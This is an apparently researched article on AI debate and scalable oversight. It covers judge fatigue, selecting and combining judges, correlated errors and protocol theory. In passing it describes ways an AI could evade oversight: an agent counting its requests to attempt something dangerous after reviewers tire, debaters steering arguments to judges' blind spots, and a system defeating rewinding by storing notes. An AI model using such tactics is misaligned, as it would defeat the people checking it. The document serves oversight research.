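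Approvals given out of fatigue can also affect later models. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a developer trains on those approvals, the next model learns to treat actions people were too tired to refuse as actions they wanted. Comparable measurements are hard to find for people who label training data through whole shifts.

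### From images to arguments

Some of the baggage screening results should carry over to judges, even though a screener searches an image for a few seconds and a judge may spend half an hour on an argument. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that people could miss by looking away, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An argument also stays in view, so a judge's task is closer to a radiologist's than to watching for a flash on a radar screen.

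Much of the low-prevalence effect in images comes from giving up the search early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. A debate judge, however, does not have to search, because the opponent points to the alleged fault, for example by naming a specific transcript.

A judge can still learn to expect one answer. If 99 of every 100 research papers she judges are sound, the debater defending the paper will nearly always be right, and she may start to demand unusually strong evidence from the critic. A critic that objects to everything, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, would strengthen this habit because most of its objections would be baseless, and she would have to detect the rare valid one.

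Judges could also become too strict when errors are rare. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, they widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe this as roughly the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Judges of AI research would seldom get prompt feedback, so they might begin to reject sound work over trivial flaws as real faults became rarer. No experiment has yet varied the share of faulty arguments in long sessions of judging debates to see whether judges miss more faults or reject more sound work.

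Developers have more control over fatigue when they collect verdicts to train a simulated judge than when a person supervises a running agent. They can keep training sessions short, choose how many faulty examples to include and discard hasty verdicts, whereas a supervisor has to respond when the agent asks. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down. An AI agent can count its own requests, while a smuggler rarely knows how long a screener has been on duty. If the agent waited until after its fiftieth request to attempt something dangerous, the relevant detection rate in Anthropic's experiment would be about 5%, not the average of 13.6%.

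## Choosing, training and combining judges

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers caught far more faults than other reviewers did. If such gaps are typical, a developer could gain more by choosing its judges well than by resting tired ones.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether anyone can tell good judges of debate from bad ones, whether training improves them, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They thought that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust becomes less biased when a debater points out the bias, while one who enjoys having the bias confirmed teaches the debaters to confirm it.

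If so, debate would have the threshold of judge ability that Irving and colleagues supposed in 2018. Irving and Askell called the idea an intuition, and noted that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, the threshold for two-answer questions is 50% accuracy, and a small improvement in the judges would matter a great deal near that point.

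To find good judges, Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think. Ideally, this screening would need no answer key, but they warned that it could introduce its own bias. In the earlier example of 100 claims, nearly every panel is wrong on five of them, the traps. Suppose two candidates each judge 76 of the 95 ordinary claims correctly, but the first also gets all five traps right and the second gets them all wrong. The first is correct on 81 claims and the second on 76. But the second agrees with the panel's majority on 81 claims and the first on only 76, so a developer who selected for agreement would choose the less accurate candidate.

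### Who judged in the experiments

| Experiment | Judges and how researchers chose them | What judges had to go on | Practice and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics debates (Barnes and colleagues) | Online marketplace workers, later capable and motivated people | The whole question, but no grasp of the physics | Ten minutes' reading at first, up to an hour later |
| One-turn debates (Parrish and colleagues) | 194 people | 90 seconds with the story | About 67 judgments each |
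| Two-turn debates (Parrish and colleagues) | 16 people | Up to five minutes with the story | A reward for abstaining, which the researchers later raised |
| Hidden stories (Michael and colleagues) | 19 people, mostly university debaters | Quotations | Also took part as debaters; scored on their stated probabilities |
| Hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 21 people | Quotations | About 45 judgments each |
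| COVID-19 debates (Rahman and colleagues) | 51 people, picked for careful reasoning from 68 with known views | Their own beliefs and cited sources | Consultancy sessions beforehand |
| Little-known technology (Carro and colleagues) | 507 first-language English speakers from the recruitment site Prolific, with an approval rate of 95% on the site | Little or no knowledge of the topic | One session each |
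| Code critiques (McAleese and colleagues) | Paid contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language | The code | About 50 minutes per piece of code |
| GPT-4's answers (Recchia and colleagues) | 106 British freelancers | Online research | 48 questions each at $17.50, later with $15 more per right answer |

These experiments compared kinds of help for judges and mostly held the judges themselves fixed. None randomly assigned judges to training or no training, or compared judges who had passed a skill test with judges who had not. Rahman and colleagues varied their judges' beliefs but picked all their debate judges in the same way. Barnes and colleagues switched to more capable people partway through, and Recchia and colleagues added a bonus for right answers, but neither group ran a comparison that would isolate the effect of its change.

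It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap between Khan and colleagues' 88% and Carro and colleagues' 58% comes from the judges. The materials, the debaters and the amount of practice also differed. A direct test would be feasible. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments from trained judges and as many from untrained ones, and the one-turn experiment collected about 13,000 judgments.

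### What selection and training did for forecasters

The best evidence that selection and training can work comes from forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won in the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

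The project recruited people through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a degree and about two hours of tests. It randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The more effective of two training courses took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Forecasters earned $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of their accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best.

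After the first year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. Mellers and colleagues scored everyone with the original form of the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question gives twice the score of the version used for the COVID-19 judges. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The second-year averages below cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

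| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A 45-minute training course cut the error scores of people working alone by about 8%, a large effect for such short training. The comparison probably understates the effect, because some of the "untrained" group had taken a different course a year earlier. Over four annual tournaments, courses of up to an hour improved solo forecasters' scores by 6% to 12%. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself.

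Elite teams did far better than that, with error scores 32–56% below those of ordinary trained teams. This could not have happened if the first year's winners had merely been lucky. If 1,000 people who are each right 80% of the time take a 50-question test, about 18 of them will get at least 46 right by luck alone, and a year later those 18 will be back at 80%. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that the elite forecasters did not fall back in this way, in that year or the next. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which used more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found that skill was consistent over time. More accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded.

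However, the 32–56% reflects more than selection. All 60 top forecasters joined elite teams, so there was no comparable group of them working alone or in ordinary teams. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Some of their advantage came from returning to a question as news arrived, which a judge who gives one verdict on a finished transcript cannot do.

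### When the right answer never arrives

Selection worked in the tournament because the outcomes became known. Over two years 199 questions closed, after an average of 102 days each, and every one added to the forecasters' scores. Selection required many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence of skill. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with past frequency, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

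Comparing judges on yes-or-no verdicts also takes many questions. If one judge is right 90% of the time and another 85%, the better judge will score higher on a 100-question test only about five times in six. A developer choosing among dozens of candidates would need several hundred questions with known answers.

Developers may never find out whether a claim such as "this experiment shows that the model is honest" is true. Irving and Askell point out that if there were another source of truth for such claims, developers could train on it directly and would not need debate. They propose measuring judges on questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers. They think this is possible because evaluating arguments is a separate skill from knowing the subject, and may transfer where knowledge does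 not. None of the experiments in the table above tested whether the best judges on one subject were also the best on another.

Some research claims can eventually be settled with more work. If the engineer approves the honesty-test script after half an hour, a colleague could later spend a full day checking it and score her verdict. Checking one verdict in 50 this way would give the developer feedback like the tournament's, but slower. It would catch carelessness and ordinary misjudgement, but not errors that come from beliefs the colleague shares with the engineer.

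Forecasters also had no opponent. The tournament asked about events such as Silvio Berlusconi's political survival, and the people involved presumably weren't trying to make the forecasts wrong. A debater in training, by contrast, looks for the judge's mistakes. Irving and Askell therefore think a judge should be assessed by whether the *winning* strategy against that judge is honest. In an experiment with unpractised debaters, honesty could win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. Human liars also give themselves away through tone of voice or the time they take to invent details, and a judge who has learned to rely on these signs would lose that advantage with an AI system.

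Their own trials suggest that training could teach judges to ask questions. In an informal debate about computational complexity, a layperson judged in favour of the liar because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout. AISI lists knowing how long to spend on each verdict as another skill that people might learn. In theory, a judge should decide quickly when a question is very easy or too hard for more thought to help.

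### Three judges and correlated errors

If single judges are not good enough, a developer can ask several. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, when voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than one voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Irving and Askell note that if each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as happened on the traps.

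Suppose that each of three judges errs on 10% of questions. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Real judges find the same questions hard. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each question an error rate, q, that all judges share, and drawing each q from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average of q is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two judges' errors is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 require α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Most questions then have a q close to zero, and a few have a q close to one.

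For a given q, two or three of the judges err with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or 3q² − 2q³. Averaging over all questions requires the average of q² and of q³:

- average of q² = (0.1 × 1.1)/(1 × 2) = 0.055
- average of q³ = (0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1)/(1 × 2 × 3) = 0.0385

The majority is therefore wrong in 3 × 0.055 − 2 × 0.0385 = 8.8% of cases. Adding two judges removes only about an eighth of the errors, and adding more hardly helps.

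| Judges voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 8.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.7% |

Even the last column may be too optimistic, because the average error and the correlation do not determine how often a panel errs. Suppose judges never err on nine questions in 11 and err 55% of the time on the other two. The average error is still 10% and the correlation still 0.5, but three judges now reach a wrong majority in 10.4% of cases, and a very large panel in 18%. To claim a benefit from voting, a developer would have to know how many questions more than half of its judges get wrong.

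### How far judges' errors coincide

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated the correlation between AI judges' errors by asking one model for several verdicts on the same comparison. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. Using five verdicts instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine percentage points, while those from the beta-binomial model were never off by more than two.

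If three judges each err 10% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.7, the majority is wrong in 9.6% of cases. At 0.95, the benefit of using three judges disappears. Human panels may well do better than this, because asking one model three times is like asking one engineer three times. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their judges were independent, although Yang and colleagues do not attribute the shortfall to any one cause.

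The closest evidence on human judges is the voting analysis by Carro and colleagues, in which simple majorities of three did about as well as expected if the judges' errors were independent. But a correlation of 0.5 between errors would lower the expected figure only from 63% to 59%, and with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the result is consistent with both independent errors and a correlation of 0.5. *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, on criminal cases, finds that having more than one judge reduces error, and that the judges don't need to deliberate about every case.

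Selecting and training judges could make their errors more correlated. In a hypothetical example, untrained judges err on 12% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1. A course lowers each judge's error rate to 10%, but because they all learn the same method, the correlation rises to 0.5. The error rate of a three-judge panel would rise from 6.1% to 8.8%, even though every member had improved. The Good Judgment Project's results do not rule out a similar effect. Its team members made better forecasts than people working alone, but those scores measure individuals and do not show whether the members' remaining errors became more alike.

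Weighting votes is a milder form of selection, and it worked slightly better than a simple majority for Carro and colleagues' judges. AISI asks whether training should give less weight to a person's unsure verdicts, or to all verdicts from poorly calibrated people. Neither would help with a trap that leaves the whole panel sure of the wrong answer.

### Juries against judge hacking

A panel might be more useful against an AI system that searches for judges' errors than the averages suggest. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes their proposal and tests parts of it.

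In the earlier example of 50 false arguments, with a single judge who had blind spots on 1% of leaf questions, there was about a 40% chance that the debater could find a flaw she would miss. A jury of three might help, because the debater then needs a flaw that at least two of them miss. The chance that one exists falls to 1.5% if the judges' blind spots are unrelated, but only to 34% if they correlate at 0.5. Adding judges therefore gives little protection unless their blind spots differ.

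Carro and colleagues found some support for this among AI judges. When panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven that mixed five models and a range of invented personal backgrounds improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The difference came partly from how judges in the minority changed their answers. In the panels of copies, they were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%).

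The mixed panels varied both the model and the background, so either could explain the result, and the researchers did not test voting with these panels. No debater tried to exploit a jury, although Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the crucial test to be the claims that a hostile debater could reach.

One compromised judge can also badly distort a panel's verdict. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on panels of AI judges, proves that under standard polling a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit, and offers a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. Majority votes are less fragile than averages, but one compromised judge still weakens them. If an AI system has learned to persuade one of three judges every time, and the other two each err independently on 10% of false claims, the panel accepts 19% of the system's false claims, compared with 2.8%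 if all three judges erred independently at the 10% rate. With five judges, one of them compromised, the panel accepts 5.2%. No way of combining judgments helps once more than half the panel shares the weakness.

To build a diverse human jury, a developer would have to choose people who make different mistakes. For the honesty-test script, the developer might add a statistician who distrusts missing data to a panel of two engineers who both think length limits are harmless. The engineers would still outvote her, so the panel would need either a second person like her or a rule that one reasoned objection triggers a full audit of the script.

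### Modelling how people decide

Choosing judges for their differences requires knowing where each one goes wrong. Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, were still calling for this research in 2026, seven years after the first call for social scientists.

*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that aimed to release a first version in September 2026, is collecting debates together with the evidence each side used and the judges' reasons for their verdicts. Its experiments move an advantage from one side to the other to test whether the winner changes. For example, judges might be right 85% of the time when the honest side gets the longer speech and 65% when the dishonest side does. An ordinary experiment would report only the average, 75%. Switching the advantage shows that length alone changes 20 verdicts in every 100, which matters because a dishonest debater could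 always choose to speak at length.

The forum essay *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, or d′) separately from how readily the judge accepts an answer (threshold). For example, a judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has the same d′, about 1.65, as a judge who accepts 79% and 20%. The first judge needs a stricter threshold, which feedback or a different reward might achieve. A judge with a low d′ needs more expertise or better help.

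The essay also suggests using what is known about human biases to train a debater that attacks the other's arguments, so that it finds the flaws a person would overlook. A model of how people err would be equally useful for misleading them. The developer would have to keep it out of ordinary training, or use it there only with debate rules under which exploiting those errors does not help a debater win.

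## Debate rules designed to tolerate judge error

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025) addresses judge errors whose locations are unknown. These are harder to handle than known errors, which a developer could steer debates away from. In the debate safety case, judge errors carry over into M, the huge computation that debate imitates, and M has to tolerate them. Irving suggests in a forum comment that better debate rules might handle some of these errors instead.

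### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving treats people as a source of answers, H, which may answer the same question differently on different occasions. He assumes that

Pr[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

where μ is a probability distribution that describes how often each question comes up. This is one way to make claim C5.1 of the safety case precise. It limits how many questions people get wrong without identifying any of them.

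In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Irving adds three rules:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions, R, on which he may overrule the judge.
2. R may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions, weighted by μ.
3. If the debate reaches a question in R, Bob replaces the human answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise the human answer stands.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can choose R to be exactly the questions that people get wrong and answer them correctly. The debate then runs as if the judge never made a mistake, and Alice loses. The developer does not need to know which of Bob's corrections are genuine.

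True claims become harder to defend, because Bob can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if some argument for her claim still holds under every set of errors Bob could choose.

Suppose the developer has repaired the honesty-test script, and Alice claims that it now counts every transcript. She can support this by reading the code, by comparing the number of files with the number of results, or by rerunning the script on a sample. Each method relies on a different kind of question, and each kind makes up 0.4% of μ. If ε is 1%, Bob can overrule two of the three kinds (0.8%) but not all three (1.2%), so Alice can still win with the third. If she had only two kinds of evidence, she would lose despite being right.

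She would also lose if people were wrong about the third kind. Their mistakes and Bob's overrulings can together affect up to 2ε (here, 2%) of the questions, so a true claim is certain to win only if its argument still holds despite errors on that many.

### How a few errors can decide many debates

Without such a rule, a debater can hack the judge just by finding a leaf question that the judge gets wrong, with no persuasion needed. In the earlier example, a debater with 50 false arguments to choose from had about a 40% chance of finding one that the judge would get wrong, and longer debates offer many more arguments to choose from.

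Suppose Alice can choose among five arguments for a false claim, each with one false part, and Bob always challenges that part. Alice must then defend it, again with a choice of five arguments. After d stages, she could have steered the debate to any of 5ᵈ false leaf claims, and she needs the judge to accept just one. If people are again wrong about 1% of leaf questions, scattered at random, the chance that she can win is

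1 − 0.99^(5ᵈ)

This is 22% after two stages, 72% after three and 99.8% after four. Bob cannot improve his play, because he already finds the false part every time. Breaking a question into smaller parts makes each part easier to judge, but also gives a dishonest debater more chances to find one that people get wrong. The overruling rule would remove Alice's advantage if the fraction of leaf questions Bob may overrule is large enough to include every one that people get wrong.

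### Which questions the error rate covers

Whether they fit depends on the distribution μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters raise. The two may be very different.

Suppose people answer 1% of ordinary test questions wrong, but half the leaf questions that trained debaters raise fall in that 1%. About half the verdicts can then be wrong, although people are no worse at answering any given question. In general, if debaters raise some questions κ times as often as they ordinarily come up (50 times in this example), the error rate can rise from ε to as much as κε.

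The developer has to decide which distribution the 1% limit on Bob refers to.

| | Limit applies to ordinary questions | Limit applies to leaf questions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer know the distribution? | Not necessarily | Yes, from the debaters' behaviour |
| Are people wrong on at most 1% of it? | Yes | No, on 50% |
| What can Bob overrule? | Every wrong answer, or an equally large share of right ones | One leaf question in 100 |
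| What can go wrong? | True claims may lose | False claims may win in 49% of debates |

If the rule is defined over ordinary questions, it still protects against false claims, at least if Bob is good enough to find the errors. But debaters may concentrate on such a narrow area that Bob can overrule almost every leaf question, including those that people answer correctly. If the rule is defined over leaf questions instead, Bob's power to overrule is suitably small, but a low error rate in ordinary tests no longer supports the assumption about human accuracy.

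### A snapshot in place of a list

To specify R completely, Bob would have to mark every possible question as "overrule" or "leave alone". For questions of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that list would have roughly 10³⁰¹ entries. If he decided case by case, he could overrule whatever he needed at the time, and nobody could tell whether his choices added up to more than ε.

Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, the technique from Barnes and colleagues' debates in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent:

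1. Bob receives the question that he and Alice will debate.
2. The developer saves a snapshot of Bob's state, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. To find out whether a leaf question is in R, the developer asks Cliff, then resets him to the snapshot.
4. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob sets the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

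Resetting Cliff prevents him from changing his policy in response to earlier questions. The check in step 4 takes no human judgment, so it can cover many questions. In a sample of 10,000, a Cliff who rejects 1% will reject about 100, give or take 20, so one who rejects 2%, or about 200, will be easy to detect.

The unsolved problem is how much Cliff has to know in advance. Before Alice makes her first argument, Cliff has to anticipate human errors on every line of argument the debate might follow, whereas Bob in an ordinary debate thinks only about the line it actually follows. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds but did not see how, because different branches can lead to the same question. If ten branches each received a tenth of the overruling budget, a question about length limits might come up in three of them, and it is unclear which branch's share should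 be used for it.

Rewinding an AI system requires control over everything it can remember. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that rewinding lets a weak checker verify certain long computations by a single AI system that may be lying. The guarantee fails if the system has outside storage that the checker does not rewind, such as a file where it can leave notes for itself.

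### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai, who had also questioned the safety case sketch, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many questions that developers want to ask judges have no known correct answers to compare the judges' answers with.

Irving replied that there were roughly two options. The first is to put more resources into some answers, for example by giving a question to a larger, more expert team with more time, and use the results to estimate ε. This also requires knowing μ, which he called hard. If such a team correctly overturned 3% of the engineers' quick verdicts, the engineers' error rate would be at least 3%, and higher if the team shared some of their errors.

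The second option is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted this was not a very good option, but expected that developers would have to set many safety parameters this way. The method shows how much error the debates can tolerate while remaining useful, but not whether people's real error rate is below that level.

Wei Dai's other objection was that Bob might overrule every answer that matters. He imagined replacing the human judge with a perfect source of answers about which computer programs eventually stop running, a problem no algorithm can solve in general. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all answers, so Bob can overrule all of them. Alice then has to prove her claim without the judge's help, even though the judge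 is never wrong.

The honesty-test script could have a similar problem. Suppose μ covers a million questions that engineers might receive, and 200 of them concern the script. If ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the answers to 10,000 questions, which could include all 200. If the limit applied to those 200 questions alone, he could overrule only two. But the developer would then have to assume that engineers are wrong about at most two of them, and a shared misunderstanding about length limits might produce 20 errors.

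Irving's reply did not address this objection. He had suggested in the post that debaters with limited computing power could use only sets of questions with a short description, but that restriction would not help here, since "everything about this script" is a very short description.

Wei Dai also asked whether Bob chooses R after seeing the question under debate. In the snapshot version, he does. If he had to choose R before seeing the question, he could no longer target one script, but Cliff would need to know people's errors on every subject in advance.

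Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought debate theory needed a much more complex account of human error. People's error rates depend on their skill, fatigue and stress, and on whether someone is manipulating them. Manipulation matters most here because it can push errors in a chosen direction.

### What other theoretical results assume about people

Three other lines of work prove results about people checking AI systems under different assumptions about human mistakes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge has to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes the protocol that the safety case uses against obfuscated arguments. Zhang and colleagues allow for people who carry out checks incorrectly.

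| Result | What people do | Assumption about their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Irving's overruling rule | Answer leaf questions | They are wrong on at most a fraction ε, in unknown places |
| Debate query complexity | Read a few bits and make a simple check | They make none |
| Prover-estimator debate | Answer the last question in a debate | They make none in the main result; an extension allows independent errors |
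| Zhang and colleagues' protocol | Carry out a series of checks | Each check goes wrong with at most a known probability, whatever the AI system says |

### Few judgments, each of them decisive

Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it can be remarkably small. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then its result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most

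log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The general result is that any problem debate can settle efficiently requires only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read at least 20. Letting her choose at random what to read could save only about three of those.

Most of these bits only specify where the judge should look, so she makes just one real decision. The protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also needs at most one human judgment, however long the computation is.

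The proof treats the judge as a machine that never misreads anything. A person with an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits would read them all correctly 79% of the time. Repeating the debate would deal with these random errors, but not with a kind of step that the judge always misunderstands. When a single decision settles a dispute about a million steps, there are no other judgments to outweigh a mistake.

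The proof also assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge would need if the debaters were weaker or if the debate depended on judgements about human values.

### Arguments that survive small mistakes

Prover-estimator debate removes the need for a debater to find the false part of an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice makes such an argument with ten parts, one of them false. Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and bets that his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how wrong he was.

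Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the part she chooses is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part into ten in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. He therefore loses very little by admitting he doesn't know where the flaw is.

Alice could still lose with a true claim if her argument is fragile, because Bob could be slightly too pessimistic about many parts at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require true claims to have stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts barely change the probability of the conclusion. In one version of the condition, changing each part by less than one percentage point must change the conclusion by less than half a point. A conclusion that needs all ten parts of an argument fails this test,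 since lowering each part from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion to about 90%. The same change hardly affects a conclusion that needs any six of the ten parts.

If the AI system can answer the questions that arise, and its arguments are stable in this sense, Alice will be right on more than 96% of questions once training has reached the intended equilibrium. This is an average, so the verdict in any one debate may still be wrong. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in an argument, so each argument must have few parts.

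The method needs stability for true claims to win but not for false claims to lose, so a lack of stability makes it less useful rather than unsafe. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest achieving stability by collecting many independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers, which all rest on one wrong assumption, would look like ten independent votes.

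The main result also takes the final human answer as the truth. If people are predictably wrong about a question, Bob earns more by predicting their mistake than by giving an honest estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work and cite Irving's proposal.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor to this protocol that gives a guarantee for every question instead of an average. Alice says which parts of her argument are true, and Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues there.

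In one example, a claim is true if most papers in a field are sound and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so checking one of these at random has at least a 25% chance of finding one she wrongly counted. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him reject such an argument as too fragile.

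With three levels of argument like the first one, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. If the debate is run 200 times, he has a 96% chance of catching it at least once. But if judges wrongly reject 1% of true leaf claims at random, a true claim will survive all 200 debates only 13% of the time.

Deeper arguments also leave less room for systematic error. To overturn the conclusion, mistakes must affect a quarter of the supporting papers at the top level, a quarter of the support for each of those, and so on. After three levels, mistakes on 1.6% of the leaf questions that Bob might raise can be enough if they fall in the worst places. Li and colleagues take human answers as correct, so their proof does not cover systematic error. They also show that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people questions and cannot use any knowledge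 of how they decide.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, require the computation as a whole to tolerate wrong answers, so that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. A single AI system records all the answers, and a checker compares a random sample of them with the answers people give. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, 300 random checks have at most about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones.

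This fraction refers to the questions that the computation asks. Because the computation is fixed in advance, the AI system cannot steer it towards people's blind spots as a debater can. However, someone has to write down the whole procedure first, which is hard for open-ended research. Human errors also count towards the fraction of wrong answers that the result tolerates. If the result tolerates 1% and people answer 0.6% of the questions wrongly, the checker has to detect lies on as few as 0.4%, which takes about 750 checks instead of 300.

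Guan and colleagues made this kind of checking more efficient by rewinding the AI system. In one test, a simple image classifier stood in for the human judge. The checker needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers to verify computations that used up to 67 million.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more tolerant of judge error by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Both would help mainly against random errors, unless the people have different blind spots.

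### Checks that people sometimes carry out wrongly

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a person questions one AI system, and the claim passes only after a series of successful checks. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes each check with probability at most

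1 − c(1 − q)

and these bounds multiply from one check to the next. If the AI system always supplies adequate answers, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least cⁿ. The table applies these bounds to a reviewer who wants to accept a false claim no more than 5% of the time.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
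|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 5% | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99% | 2 | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 3 | 73% |

The first row repeats the earlier example of a conference schedule with 20 requirements. A few strong checks work much better than many weak ones. A reviewer who makes more mistakes needs only a few more checks to keep false claims out, but she then rejects nearly every true claim.

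Splitting a large task into smaller checks can still help if each check is much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify a matrix multiplication with the same total effort. Redoing the whole calculation correctly would expose any error, but a person who gets it right 93.8% of the time might accept a false result in up to 6.2% of cases. With five short randomised tests, that limit falls to 3.3%, and the person still accepts a true result at least 91% of the time. These figures are based on assumed levels of difficulty, not measurements of people.

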